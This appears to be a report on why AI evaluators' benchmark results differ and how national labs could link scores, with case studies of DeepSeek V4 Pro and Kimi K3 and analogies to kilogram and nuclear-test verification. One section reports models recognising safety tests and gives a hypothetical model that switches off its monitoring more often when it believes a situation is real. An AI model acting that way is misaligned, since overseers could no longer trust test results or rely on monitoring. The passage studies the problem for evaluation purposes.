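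Evaluators usually limit this work in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, but a dollar limit would give a different comparison. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a simulated attack with a limit of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 71 V4 Pro runs. A token limit shows which model does more with the same amount of text, but an attacker with little money would care about the cost.

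In the earlier example, changing the number of attempts raised Heron's score from 20 percent to 89 percent. The way evaluators handle refusals can also affect the score. V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's cyber tasks, and the evaluators got round this by asking again a few times. An evaluator who counted each refusal as a failure would have reported a lower score.

A small difference in scores is more likely to be due to chance when a test has fewer questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 percent, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

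A program can grade some answers, but others need a person or another AI model to judge them. Two laboratories that use different AI judges can grade the same answer differently. The Network advises evaluators to check AI judges against human judgements on a representative sample, and to keep the judge's logs as well as the tested model's.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the missing six months

CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were held-out (private) tests: PortBench, which CAISI built, and the "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which a few outside parties may have seen. The table compares V4 Pro with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5.

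| Benchmark | Task | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (held out) | Rewriting a tool in another programming language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research problems in science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
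| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics contest | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics contest | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics contest | 96% | 94% | 99% |

CAISI combined these results using a statistical model from exam scoring and found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested.

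V4 Pro's lag behind Opus 4.6 comes from three tests in the table. It trails by 14 points on hacking, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. On the other six tests, V4 Pro averages 87.8 percent and Opus 4.6 averages 87.2 percent. CAISI and DeepSeek therefore agree more than their headlines suggest, and most of the dispute is about whether those three tests should count.

DeepSeek published some unflattering results, which is evidence against selective reporting as the reason its results differ from CAISI's. Its main comparison has 22 benchmarks, and V4 Pro did worse than Opus 4.6 on 13 of the 21 that have scores for both. DeepSeek also wrote that its model's performance on standard reasoning tests suggested it was three to six months behind the best models. The claim of near parity is CAISI's summary of DeepSeek's data and goes further than DeepSeek did. However, DeepSeek's comparison leaves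 out ARC-AGI-2 and has no dedicated hacking test. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, which is an advantage, but an evaluator can still choose tests in advance that it expects a rival's model to do badly on.

Contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, may also explain the different results. V4 Pro's weak results on both held-out tests fit this explanation. The findings of *How far behind are open models?* also fit it. Across 17 benchmarks, open models trailed closed ones by roughly 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

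But the held-out tests also measure different skills from the public ones, so a model could do well on a mathematics contest and badly on ARC-AGI-2 without having seen any answers. The hacking result also suggests that contamination isn't the whole explanation. CAISI drew those challenges from a university's training platform, so some solutions may well have been online, yet V4 Pro still did poorly. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would need to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones and compare the scores.

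DeepSeek has its own private test of 30 coding tasks from its engineers' daily work. V4 Pro passed 67 percent of them and Opus 4.5 passed 70 percent, a difference of one task. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, five months before V4 Pro, so even this test seems to show a lag of more than two months.

Test settings explain part of the gap between evaluators' results. CAISI and DeepSeek both measured V4 Pro at about 90 percent on GPQA-Diamond, which CAISI ran partly to check that it had set the model up correctly. But on SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek reported 80.6 percent and CAISI reported 74 percent. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, agent software and token budget.

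| Setting on SWE-Bench Verified | DeepSeek | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Its own, with a command line and a file editor | The standard agent in Inspect, a public testing framework |
| Limit | 500 steps, with up to 512,000 tokens in view | 500,000 weighted tokens |
| V4 Pro | 80.6% | 74% |
| Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 79% |

Although CAISI used the same settings for every model, its setup lowered V4 Pro's score by almost 7 points and Opus 4.6's by only about 2. CAISI ran its hacking test and PortBench with the same agent software, so the setup could also explain some of V4 Pro's deficit on those tests. It probably doesn't explain the deficit on ARC-AGI-2, because those puzzles don't normally require an agent.

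Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, found a similar pattern in CAISI's evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models. CAISI's scores on question-and-answer tests were close to DeepSeek's own, but its scores on SWE-Bench Verified were very different. DeepSeek apparently hasn't published a reply about V4 Pro. It could settle part of the dispute by running its own agent software under CAISI's token limit.

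Results also depend on how evaluators combine scores. A simple average of the nine scores puts V4 Pro 4.8 points behind Opus 4.6. CAISI gives each of the five domains equal weight, so the single hacking test counts as much as all three mathematics contests together. Averaging the same scores that way widens the gap to 7.7 points.

The most likely explanation is that V4 Pro really was weaker at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, and that CAISI's agent settings somewhat exaggerated the weakness. UK AISI's results support this. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, a model released five months earlier, on 70 short cyber tasks, but it fell below Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 on a long simulated attack. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older than V4 Pro and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it was new. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it didn't look for settings that suited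 them.

An overall lag can mislead officials about particular dangers. V4 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience, which includes chemistry and biology. Those scores give no reason to expect eight months' warning before a Chinese model could give expert help with a nerve agent, though a minister who read only that Chinese models were eight months behind might expect it.

### Whether the gap is growing

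Evaluators also disagree about the trend. Brand and Lambert (2026) point out in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that CAISI's chart shows American models pulling further ahead. UK AISI found the gap narrowing in cyber skills, with leading open models trailing by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 but by only 4 to 7 months in 2026. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's result with an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, on which the gap had stayed about the same. The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda. That may be true, but UK AISI, a British government body that works closely with CAISI, also found a different trend.

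Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI's estimate of eight months is close to this average. The range is wide enough that a chart could show the gap growing or shrinking, depending on which models and tests it includes.

The gap between Chinese and US models sounds much more dramatic when reported as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 percent for June 2026, down from 9 percent in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October. These figures are hard to compare with a lag in months because a percentage gap shrinks when the best models answer nearly every question correctly. In CAISI's table, V4 Pro is about 2 points behind GPT-5.5 on the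 three mathematics contests and 33 points behind on ARC-AGI-2.

### Kimi K3's two reputations

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. On 20 July, China Daily's *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis had given the model 57 on its general index, third in the world behind one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. Three days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 "significantly below" the leading models at hacking.

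The joint assessment used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent security flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model learns about a flaw and tries to build an attack from it, earning credit for each stage it reaches. In *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, compared with 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2, the strongest earlier open model, and an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models.

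Those figures depend on the partial credit. In the last stage, the attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never reached that stage, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. A grader who counted only complete attacks would have reported 0 percent for Kimi K3 and 49 percent for the American models from the same runs.

UK AISI and CAISI also used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven. An evaluator could therefore report that Kimi K3 completed 53 percent of the steps on average, that it succeeded in 10 percent of its attempts, or that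 it can complete the attack, as the best models in the world can.

The Chinese and Anglo-American accounts of Moonshot's Kimi K3 measure different abilities, so they do not contradict each other. China Daily's figure came from an independent tester and covers general ability, while the two governments' figures cover hacking. The governments' joint assessment was preliminary because the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited the tests evaluators could run. They based its overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone, but used more tests for the other models. But the simulated attack put the models in the same order as ExploitBench, so the ranking is probably right.

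The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, could explain the uneven results. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 this way on an Anthropic model. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking help, so a model trained on those answers would pick up general skills but not advanced hacking. The scores fit this theory, but they would look the same if Moonshot had spent less effort on hacking.

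The evaluators measured the full capabilities of the closed American models by switching off safeguards that the public can't switch off. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Anyone who wants to break into a company could therefore find Kimi K3 more useful than an American model that scores twice as high but refuses to help. An assessment of misuse needs results with safeguards on and with them off.

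### Joint tests among allies

In a pilot exercise in November 2024, members of the Network tried running the same tests together on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. Evaluators from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when asked about a text it had been given.

A shared test plan can still produce a slightly different test in each language. The ten-language exercise of February 2025 used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts, and its AI judge was more reliable in some languages than in others. Members concluded that they needed clearer instructions for human graders and translations that suited the local culture. A literal translation of a request about fraud, for example, may describe a scam that nobody in the target country would attempt.

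A third exercise, in mid-2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests on cybersecurity. The participants focused more on how to run such tests than on which model did best. That was sensible because an agent can take a different route through a task each time, and evaluators have to decide whether the model, the tools or the test environment caused a failure.

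### What the Network has agreed

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the list of agreed practices that the members published in early 2026. Evaluators should decide what they are measuring before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are. They should describe each test separately, check transcripts for problems, and consider different languages and cultures. They should also make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

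These practices would have clarified much of the argument over V4 Pro. CAISI followed most of them, and its separate scores show that three tests produced the lag.

The members had not settled how much to disclose about dangerous capabilities, how flexible a standard report template should be, or what an evaluator with little money should do first. They also disagreed about whether every test needs a "risk model", an account of how the measured ability could lead to harm. They agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems, including the tools and software around a model, but didn't yet know how best to do it.

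The July guidance is more detailed. It recommends that evaluators grade answers the same way for every model, but it lets them vary prompts and settings if the aim is to find each model's best performance. They should record every change and why they made it. They should also compare some early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences, much as CAISI did with GPQA-Diamond.

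Evaluators who adjust their prompts until the score rises can fit them to particular questions. The Network therefore suggests splitting a test into three parts: a handful of questions for exploring, 70 to 80 percent for tuning the settings, and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. For Maryland's 200 chemistry questions, that might mean 4, 150 and 46. This method prevents overfitting but makes the result less precise. If Heron answered half of the final 46 correctly, the margin of error would be about 14 points, compared with 7 for all 200. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb. A laboratory with a small test should probably write more questions before following them.

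The guidance mainly concerns tests that a computer can grade, such as multiple-choice questions. It leaves out tests of safeguards and of how models tend to behave, and it refers readers elsewhere for the problems of testing agents. CAISI and DeepSeek already agreed on GPQA-Diamond, which the guidance covers well. Their disagreement over SWE-Bench Verified came from agent software and budgets, on which the Network has so far offered the least guidance.

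These practices aren't specific to one country's politics, but the American government has made them harder to present as neutral science. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A Chinese official could quote that sentence to reject the Network's guidance, including its advice about confidence intervals.

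### Models that recognise a test

Some models can recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in real use. In June 2026 Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, reported that Chinese models were catching up with American ones at recognising tests. It tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu with fictional scenarios, developed by Anthropic, that threaten the model's goals or continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising the test to nearly the American level within a few months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost 80 percent on this measure. DeepSeek V4 Pro noted in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional.

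Neo Research attributes the rise to the models' greater overall ability, so it could have happened without developers training for it. Recognising a test also doesn't prove that a model is trying to deceive anyone. A model that treats a scenario as fiction may play along, which could make it look worse than it is.

Two laboratories can still get different results if a model recognises one laboratory's test more often than the other's. Suppose Heron switches off its monitoring program in 20 percent of cases when it takes the situation as real, but in only 2 percent when it recognises a test. The Shanghai laboratory uses a crude scenario that Heron recognises 80 percent of the time, and the Maryland laboratory uses a realistic one that it recognises 10 percent of the time. Shanghai will measure a rate of 5.6 percent and Maryland 18.2 percent. If Heron's developer later trains it on material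 that describes Maryland's scenario, Heron will recognise that test more often and Maryland's figure will fall too, although Heron will be no less dangerous when it is used in Rotterdam.

The Network asks evaluators to report the score along with any signs that the model recognised it was being tested. Evaluators can find some signs by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks such as DeepSeek V4 Pro's, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure unwritten recognition. If the Shanghai and Maryland laboratories exchanged transcripts as well as scores, each could at least check whether the other's scenario had been too easy to recognise as a test.

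## How results from two test systems can be put on one scale

The laboratories in Shanghai and Maryland will probably keep using different questions, many of which will stay secret. They could still compare results if they had a statistical formula for converting scores. Exam boards have long used such formulas to compare students who took different tests, but AI evaluators have only begun to adopt them. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on CAISI's research blog, lists how to compare or combine the results of different evaluations among the field's open questions.

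### Ability minus difficulty

The usual method is item response theory, which gives every model a number for its ability and every task a number for its difficulty. In the simplest version, the chance p that a model solves a task depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The formula is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. A model has a 50 percent chance of success on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and its chance approaches 100 percent on much easier tasks and zero on much harder ones.

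A model's odds of success on a task, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. Difficulty cancels out when we divide one model's odds by another's on the same task, so the stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task. If this assumption of a constant factor holds, evaluators can compare two models that took different tests.

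CAISI used this version to rank DeepSeek V4 Pro, and stretched the scale so that every 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a gap of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of:

3^(460 / 200) ≈ 12.5

If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then 12.5 to 1, which is a chance of about 93 percent.

| V4 Pro's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
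|---|---|
| 1% | 11% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

CAISI gives each score a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap is 460 points, give or take 40, and the factor lies between about 10 and 16.

The factor of 12.5 applies to single tasks and doesn't appear in CAISI's published percentages. On hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent and V4 Pro 32 percent, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only about 5 times as high, and most of the other benchmarks show a smaller ratio. The main reason is probably that a benchmark averages over easy and hard tasks, which shrinks the ratio. Suppose V4 Pro's chances on three tasks are 1, 50 and 99 percent. If GPT-5.5's odds are 12.5 times as high on each task, its chances are about 11, 93 and 99.9 percent. The average scores are then 50 and 68 percent, a ratio of odds of about 2.

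### The missing constant

Suppose the Shanghai laboratory has tested Crane, an invented Chinese model that nobody outside China can use, and the Maryland laboratory has tested Osprey, an invented American model that nobody in China can use. Each laboratory used its own private tasks and its own scale. On both scales, a 200-point increase triples the odds. Crane scored 700 in Shanghai and Osprey scored 1,100 in Maryland.

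Those two numbers don't show which model is stronger. A Shanghai task with a difficulty of 600 is 100 points below Crane's ability, so Crane solves it about 63 percent of the time. If the laboratory added 500 to every ability and difficulty on its scale, the task would be at 1,100 and Crane at 1,200, so the gap and the prediction would stay the same. Crane would now appear stronger than Osprey, and neither laboratory would have any results that contradict this.

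*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, addresses the same problem within a single collection of results. It sets the difficulty of one benchmark, a test of common sense called WinoGrande, to zero. This is harmless when the results all connect, because it only decides where the zero goes. Two unconnected collections each have their own zero, and the distance between the zeros depends on the models and tasks, so it cannot be set by convention.

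### Finding the constant with anchors

An anchor is a test item or model that two test systems share. Suppose both laboratories run Heron and two other invented open-weight models, Plover and Egret.

| Model | Score in Shanghai | Score in Maryland | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plover | 400 | 700 | 300 |
| Heron | 500 | 840 | 340 |
| Egret | 600 | 920 | 320 |
| Crane | 700 | Not tested | |
| Osprey | Not tested | 1,100 | |

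The average difference is 320 points, so the laboratories add 320 to every Shanghai number. This puts Crane at 1,020, 80 points behind Osprey. On a task that Crane solves half the time, Osprey should succeed about 61 percent of the time.

The laboratories can also predict results for tests nobody has run. The Shanghai task with a difficulty of 600 has a difficulty of 920 on the common scale, so Osprey should solve it about 73 percent of the time. If Osprey's developer later allowed the Shanghai laboratory to run Osprey on a few dozen such tasks, both sides could check whether the link between the scales predicts its results correctly.

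The laboratories could calculate a constant from one anchor, but a single anchor would not reveal a mistake. With three, the differences range from 300 to 340, so the laboratories know that Crane's converted score could easily be off by 20 points. If a fourth anchor gave a difference of 520, they would suspect a fault, such as a badly configured copy of the model or a model that had trained on one side's questions. They also need anchors of different strengths to check whether the difference grows steadily from weak models to strong ones. If it did, the two scales would have different units as well as different zeros, and adding a constant would not be enough.

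An anchor model is useful only if it gets some tasks right and some wrong on both tests. A model that scores zero in Shanghai could be slightly or far too weak for the test, and the formula cannot distinguish the two cases. Epoch AI applies a similar rule to its scores for particular fields, such as mathematics, by requiring a model to score between 5 and 95 percent on at least two of the field's benchmarks.

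### Why open models make good anchors

The two laboratories could use shared tasks as anchors, but those tasks may not stay useful for long. Suppose they exchange twenty private tasks, and the tasks leak to Chinese developers, who train on them. The tasks would look 100 points easier in Shanghai than they should. The calculated difference between the scales would rise from 320 to about 420, and Crane's converted score would rise to 1,120, ahead of Osprey. Every other Chinese model's converted score would rise too, even if the model never saw the tasks. American developers could cause the opposite error in the same way.

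An open-weight model avoids most of this trouble because each laboratory can run it on its own machines, keep its questions private and exchange only the scores. American evaluators already run such models without revealing their private questions. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented cloud graphics processors, so DeepSeek never saw the private tasks. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes a similar test, in which METR ran another DeepSeek model on tasks that included a held-out set of 69. If the Shanghai laboratory tested the same copies of those models, the two sides would have anchors without sharing any questions.

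The downloaded weights also don't change, so a model that a laboratory downloaded in January cannot have trained on a question written in March. A closed model is a poorer anchor because its developer can update or withdraw it and usually sees the questions that evaluators send.

The laboratories would still have to agree on the exact model file, numerical precision and agent software used for each anchor. A setup that lowered an anchor's score, as CAISI's apparently did with V4 Pro on one coding test, would distort every converted score. The laboratories would also have to replace old anchors as models improve, with enough overlap between old and new to keep the scales connected.

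### Merging dozens of benchmarks

Ho and colleagues tried linking 38 benchmarks. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Many of the models had no benchmark in common. The researchers dropped any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks so that the rest would overlap enough to be placed on one scale.

Their formula has one more number for each benchmark:

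score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is again the logistic function. The extra number, α, is the slope. A benchmark whose tasks are about equally hard has a steep slope, because a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. The slope is shallower when the tasks vary widely in difficulty.

The program finds the numbers that best reproduce the known scores, usually in a few seconds. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability number of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, this single number explained an average of 81 percent of the variation in scores. The method therefore works well enough to show general progress, even though the scores came from different evaluators who often used different settings.

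Ho and colleagues fitted average scores, while CAISI fitted results on individual tasks. Averages are easier to get, but they make the result depend on how tasks are grouped into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves makes it count twice, even though the models' answers are the same.

Epoch AI keeps an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which fixes its zero and the size of a point with two models instead of a benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. When new results arrive, the scores of older models can shift slightly even if nobody has retested them. That is reasonable for research, but if a government wrote "models above 160" into a law, a model could move into or out of the law's scope because of these shifts.

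The index already puts Chinese and American models on one scale because Epoch AI tests many models itself and collects scores that other people publish. The index can't link private government tests unless both governments release scores for some of the same models.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that a task is equally hard for every model of the same ability. This assumption fails when something unrelated to that ability affects the result, such as the language of the question. Suppose the Shanghai tasks are in Chinese and are 100 points harder for American models because of the wording. If all the anchors are Chinese, the laboratories will still calculate a difference of 320 and predict that Osprey solves the task from the earlier example 73 percent of the time. The true figure would be 61 percent, and an official in Shanghai who saw it might attribute the shortfall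 to Osprey's chemistry rather than its Chinese.

The laboratories can check for this by using open models from both countries as anchors, such as DeepSeek's and OpenAI's gpt-oss. In this example, the American anchors would give a difference of about 420 instead of 320, which would reveal the problem. The laboratories could then translate the tasks or drop the ones that caused it.

Using open-weight models as anchors may also distort the link. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. If the anchors do unusually well on one laboratory's public questions but not on the other's private ones, the formula will be wrong for closed models without such tuning.

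Models also have more than one ability. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. They cite an analysis of much the same data in which two numbers explained most of the variation in scores. The first measured general capability. The second, named "Claudiness" in the analysis, measured strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and mathematics.

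A single general scale can hide dangerous specialised skills, which matters more for safety than for a general ranking. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low on its index despite being very capable in its field. A model that was excellent at designing toxins and poor at everything else would look harmless. Evaluators comparing dangers should therefore link hacking tests with hacking tests and chemistry tests with chemistry tests. Each link would need its own anchors, and there may not be enough results to build every link.

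Refusal scores are harder to link than ability scores because laboratories may disagree about which answer is better. Both laboratories want Heron to refuse a request for a nerve agent, but they might disagree about a request for a working attack on a known software flaw. The Maryland laboratory might count a refusal as a failure, since people who defend computer systems need such code for testing, while the Shanghai laboratory counts it as a success. A more cautious model would then score higher in Shanghai and lower in Maryland, and no constant could align the two scales. Political questions have the same problem, since NIST treats agreement with official Chinese claims as a sign of censorship, while Chinese regulators require some such agreement.

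### How national laboratories compare kilograms

Measurement laboratories solved a similar problem for weights, voltages and many other quantities, and American and Chinese laboratories still work together on it under the Metre Convention, an 1875 treaty. In 1999 the directors of laboratories from 38 member states and two international organisations signed an arrangement to recognise one another's measurements, according to AIST's *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*. BIPM's *CIPM MRA participants* shows that NIST, China's National Institute of Metrology and Russia's standards agency have taken part since it began on 14 October 1999.

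CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999) describes a technical arrangement between laboratories that creates no binding rights or duties in national or international law. The arrangement relies on "key comparisons", in which several laboratories measure the same object, or objects that one of them can compare directly, and publish how far each result lies from a common reference value. The CIPM committee supervises the work, and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris, coordinates it.

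The rules make it hard to hide a bad result. Under BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021), a result is incomplete without a stated uncertainty. If a result looks odd, the laboratory in charge asks the participant to check its arithmetic, but doesn't reveal the size or direction of the discrepancy. A participant can't withdraw a result that disagrees with the others unless something outside its own work, such as a damaged weight, caused the disagreement. AI evaluators could adopt all of these rules for anchor models. Withholding the size and direction of a discrepancy would help because a laboratory that knew its score was 40 points too high could easily find a reason to change its settings.

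Not every laboratory can join every worldwide comparison, so regional groups run their own and link them to the worldwide one. BIPM requires some laboratories to take part in both and recommends at least two. These laboratories play the same role as Heron, Plover and Egret in the example. *Linking CIPM and RMO Comparisons* (Bodnar and Possolo, 2025) describes three ways to calculate the link, from a simple adjustment to a Bayesian model that represents effects common to the linking laboratories.

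The latest comparison of kilograms shows that laboratories still compare measurements despite political rivalry. Since 2019 the kilogram has been defined by a constant of nature, so any laboratory with good enough equipment can produce one. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) describes how ten institutes tested whether their kilograms agreed. NIST used a Kibble balance, which weighs an object against an electromagnetic force, and the Chinese institute used a variant called a joule balance. Others used nearly perfect silicon spheres. Each institute sent one or two weights to BIPM, which compared them. Taiwan's laboratory took part as "Chinese Taipei", and it appears in the same table as the Chinese institute despite the dispute over Taiwan's status.

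In the previous comparison, in 2021, BIPM put the Chinese kilogram 0.0172 milligrams above the reference value and the American one 0.0006 milligrams below it, a difference of about 18 parts in a billion. Laboratories had already disagreed in 2017, when eight results for the constant that now defines the kilogram varied more than their stated uncertainties could explain. The committee responsible for mass therefore decided that laboratories should base their calibrations on an agreed "consensus value" until their experiments agreed better. This value came into use in February 2021, and the committee updates it after each comparison.

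This was possible partly because everyone agrees what mass is and a metal weight stays useful for decades. AI evaluation has no agreed unit for how much a model helps someone make a nerve agent, and its standards go out of date quickly. BIPM allows up to eighteen months for a standard to travel between laboratories, by which time an anchor model would be far behind the newest ones. But models can be copied, so both sides can download Heron on the same day without sending anything through customs.

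The largest gap is in institutions, since no body comparable to BIPM coordinates AI tests. BIPM belongs to neither bloc, has routine procedures for disputes, and maintains a public database that held 1,288 key comparisons in November 2026, according to BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities*. The Network comes closest, but it doesn't include China. Evaluators could still copy a more modest BIPM practice, the "pilot study", which lets a laboratory that is new to a comparison see how its results compare without having its name published in the database. Chinese and American evaluators might find a first exchange easier on those terms.

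### Measuring each other's nuclear explosions

The United States and the Soviet Union spent years in a dispute that turned partly on a missing constant. In 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the Hiroshima bomb. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves that reached stations outside the Soviet Union. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, they used a formula of this form:

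M = A + B log q + bias

M is the strength of the waves, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B come from past explosions of known size. The bias depends on the ground under the test site. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of the waves' energy, so an explosion of the same size looks larger where the rock is cooler. In 1965 an American test in Alaska had a yield of 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula gave 300.

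Evernden and Marsh (1987) noted that the United States had published enough yields to calibrate the formula for Nevada. It had no Soviet explosion of known yield to calibrate it for Kazakhstan. The treaty's original protocol would have provided known yields, because each side was to give the yields of two tests for every geologically distinct area. But this exchange depended on ratification, which the American government put off, and the two sides didn't exchange yields until June 1988.

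In the meantime the Americans had to guess the bias. In 1977 an Air Force review panel accepted that a correction was necessary, but recommended only about half of what the seismic data suggested because it wanted to be sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. This smaller correction made legal tests near the limit look like violations, and from 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches. With the best estimate of the bias, a few tests still came out above 150 kilotons, but no more than random error would explain.

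The two governments agreed to compare their methods directly. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* says that weapons scientists from both countries met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats with the dispute over verification. In May 1988 the foreign ministers signed an agreement for two explosions, one at each side's test site, with both sides taking measurements on site. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, that September.

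The American method, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and how fast the cable shortened showed the size of the explosion. The Reagan administration had argued that this was more accurate than seismic measurement from a distance. But the method needed very exact knowledge of the site, because a one-metre error in the distance to the bomb could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

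In Nevada, CORRTEX gave between 155 and 163 kilotons, according to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite. The American test seemed to exceed the limit when measured by the method the Americans preferred. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The figures don't really conflict, because the CORRTEX readings were only 11 to 16 percent higher and the administration had claimed accuracy only to within a factor of 1.3, or about 30 percent.

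Scientists also recorded the Soviet explosion at four seismic stations within 750 kilometres. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, used the formula for Nevada to estimate a yield of 118 kilotons from waves that travel through the Earth's crust. Outsiders could not check this estimate against the official yield because the American government refused to release that figure, even though the Soviet government had given permission.

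The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990. The James Martin Center credits the trust that the experiment built, and Soviet participants said that meeting the American scientists mattered more than the measurements. But Van der Vink and Paine, who worked respectively for a seismology consortium and an environmental group that opposed nuclear testing, argue that seismic methods had been good enough all along and that American officials promoted CORRTEX partly to delay a complete test ban. Relations between the two countries were also improving quickly under Gorbachev, so the experiment doesn't fully explain the ratification. It still shows that rivals can compare instruments on some of their most secret work when both governments want to.

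An AI version would have no known right answer to check against. The country that set off a bomb could measure its yield independently by chemical analysis of the debris, so each side could learn how accurate its method was. The laboratories in Shanghai and Maryland could find that their chemistry tests agree about Heron and still both be wrong about whether it would help a real attacker. A better linking formula can't settle this question, which Keller and colleagues would call one of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what its users think it measures.

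The two governments also haven't agreed on any limit like the 150-kiloton one, which gave each side a definite reason to measure. Access is unequal too. Each superpower opened a test site to the other in 1988, but Chinese laboratories can't obtain the weights of the strongest American models. An American developer could restore the balance by letting Chinese evaluators run their own tasks on a closed model under supervision. The developer would probably see the tasks, so the evaluators would do best to write new ones for the visit and never reuse them.

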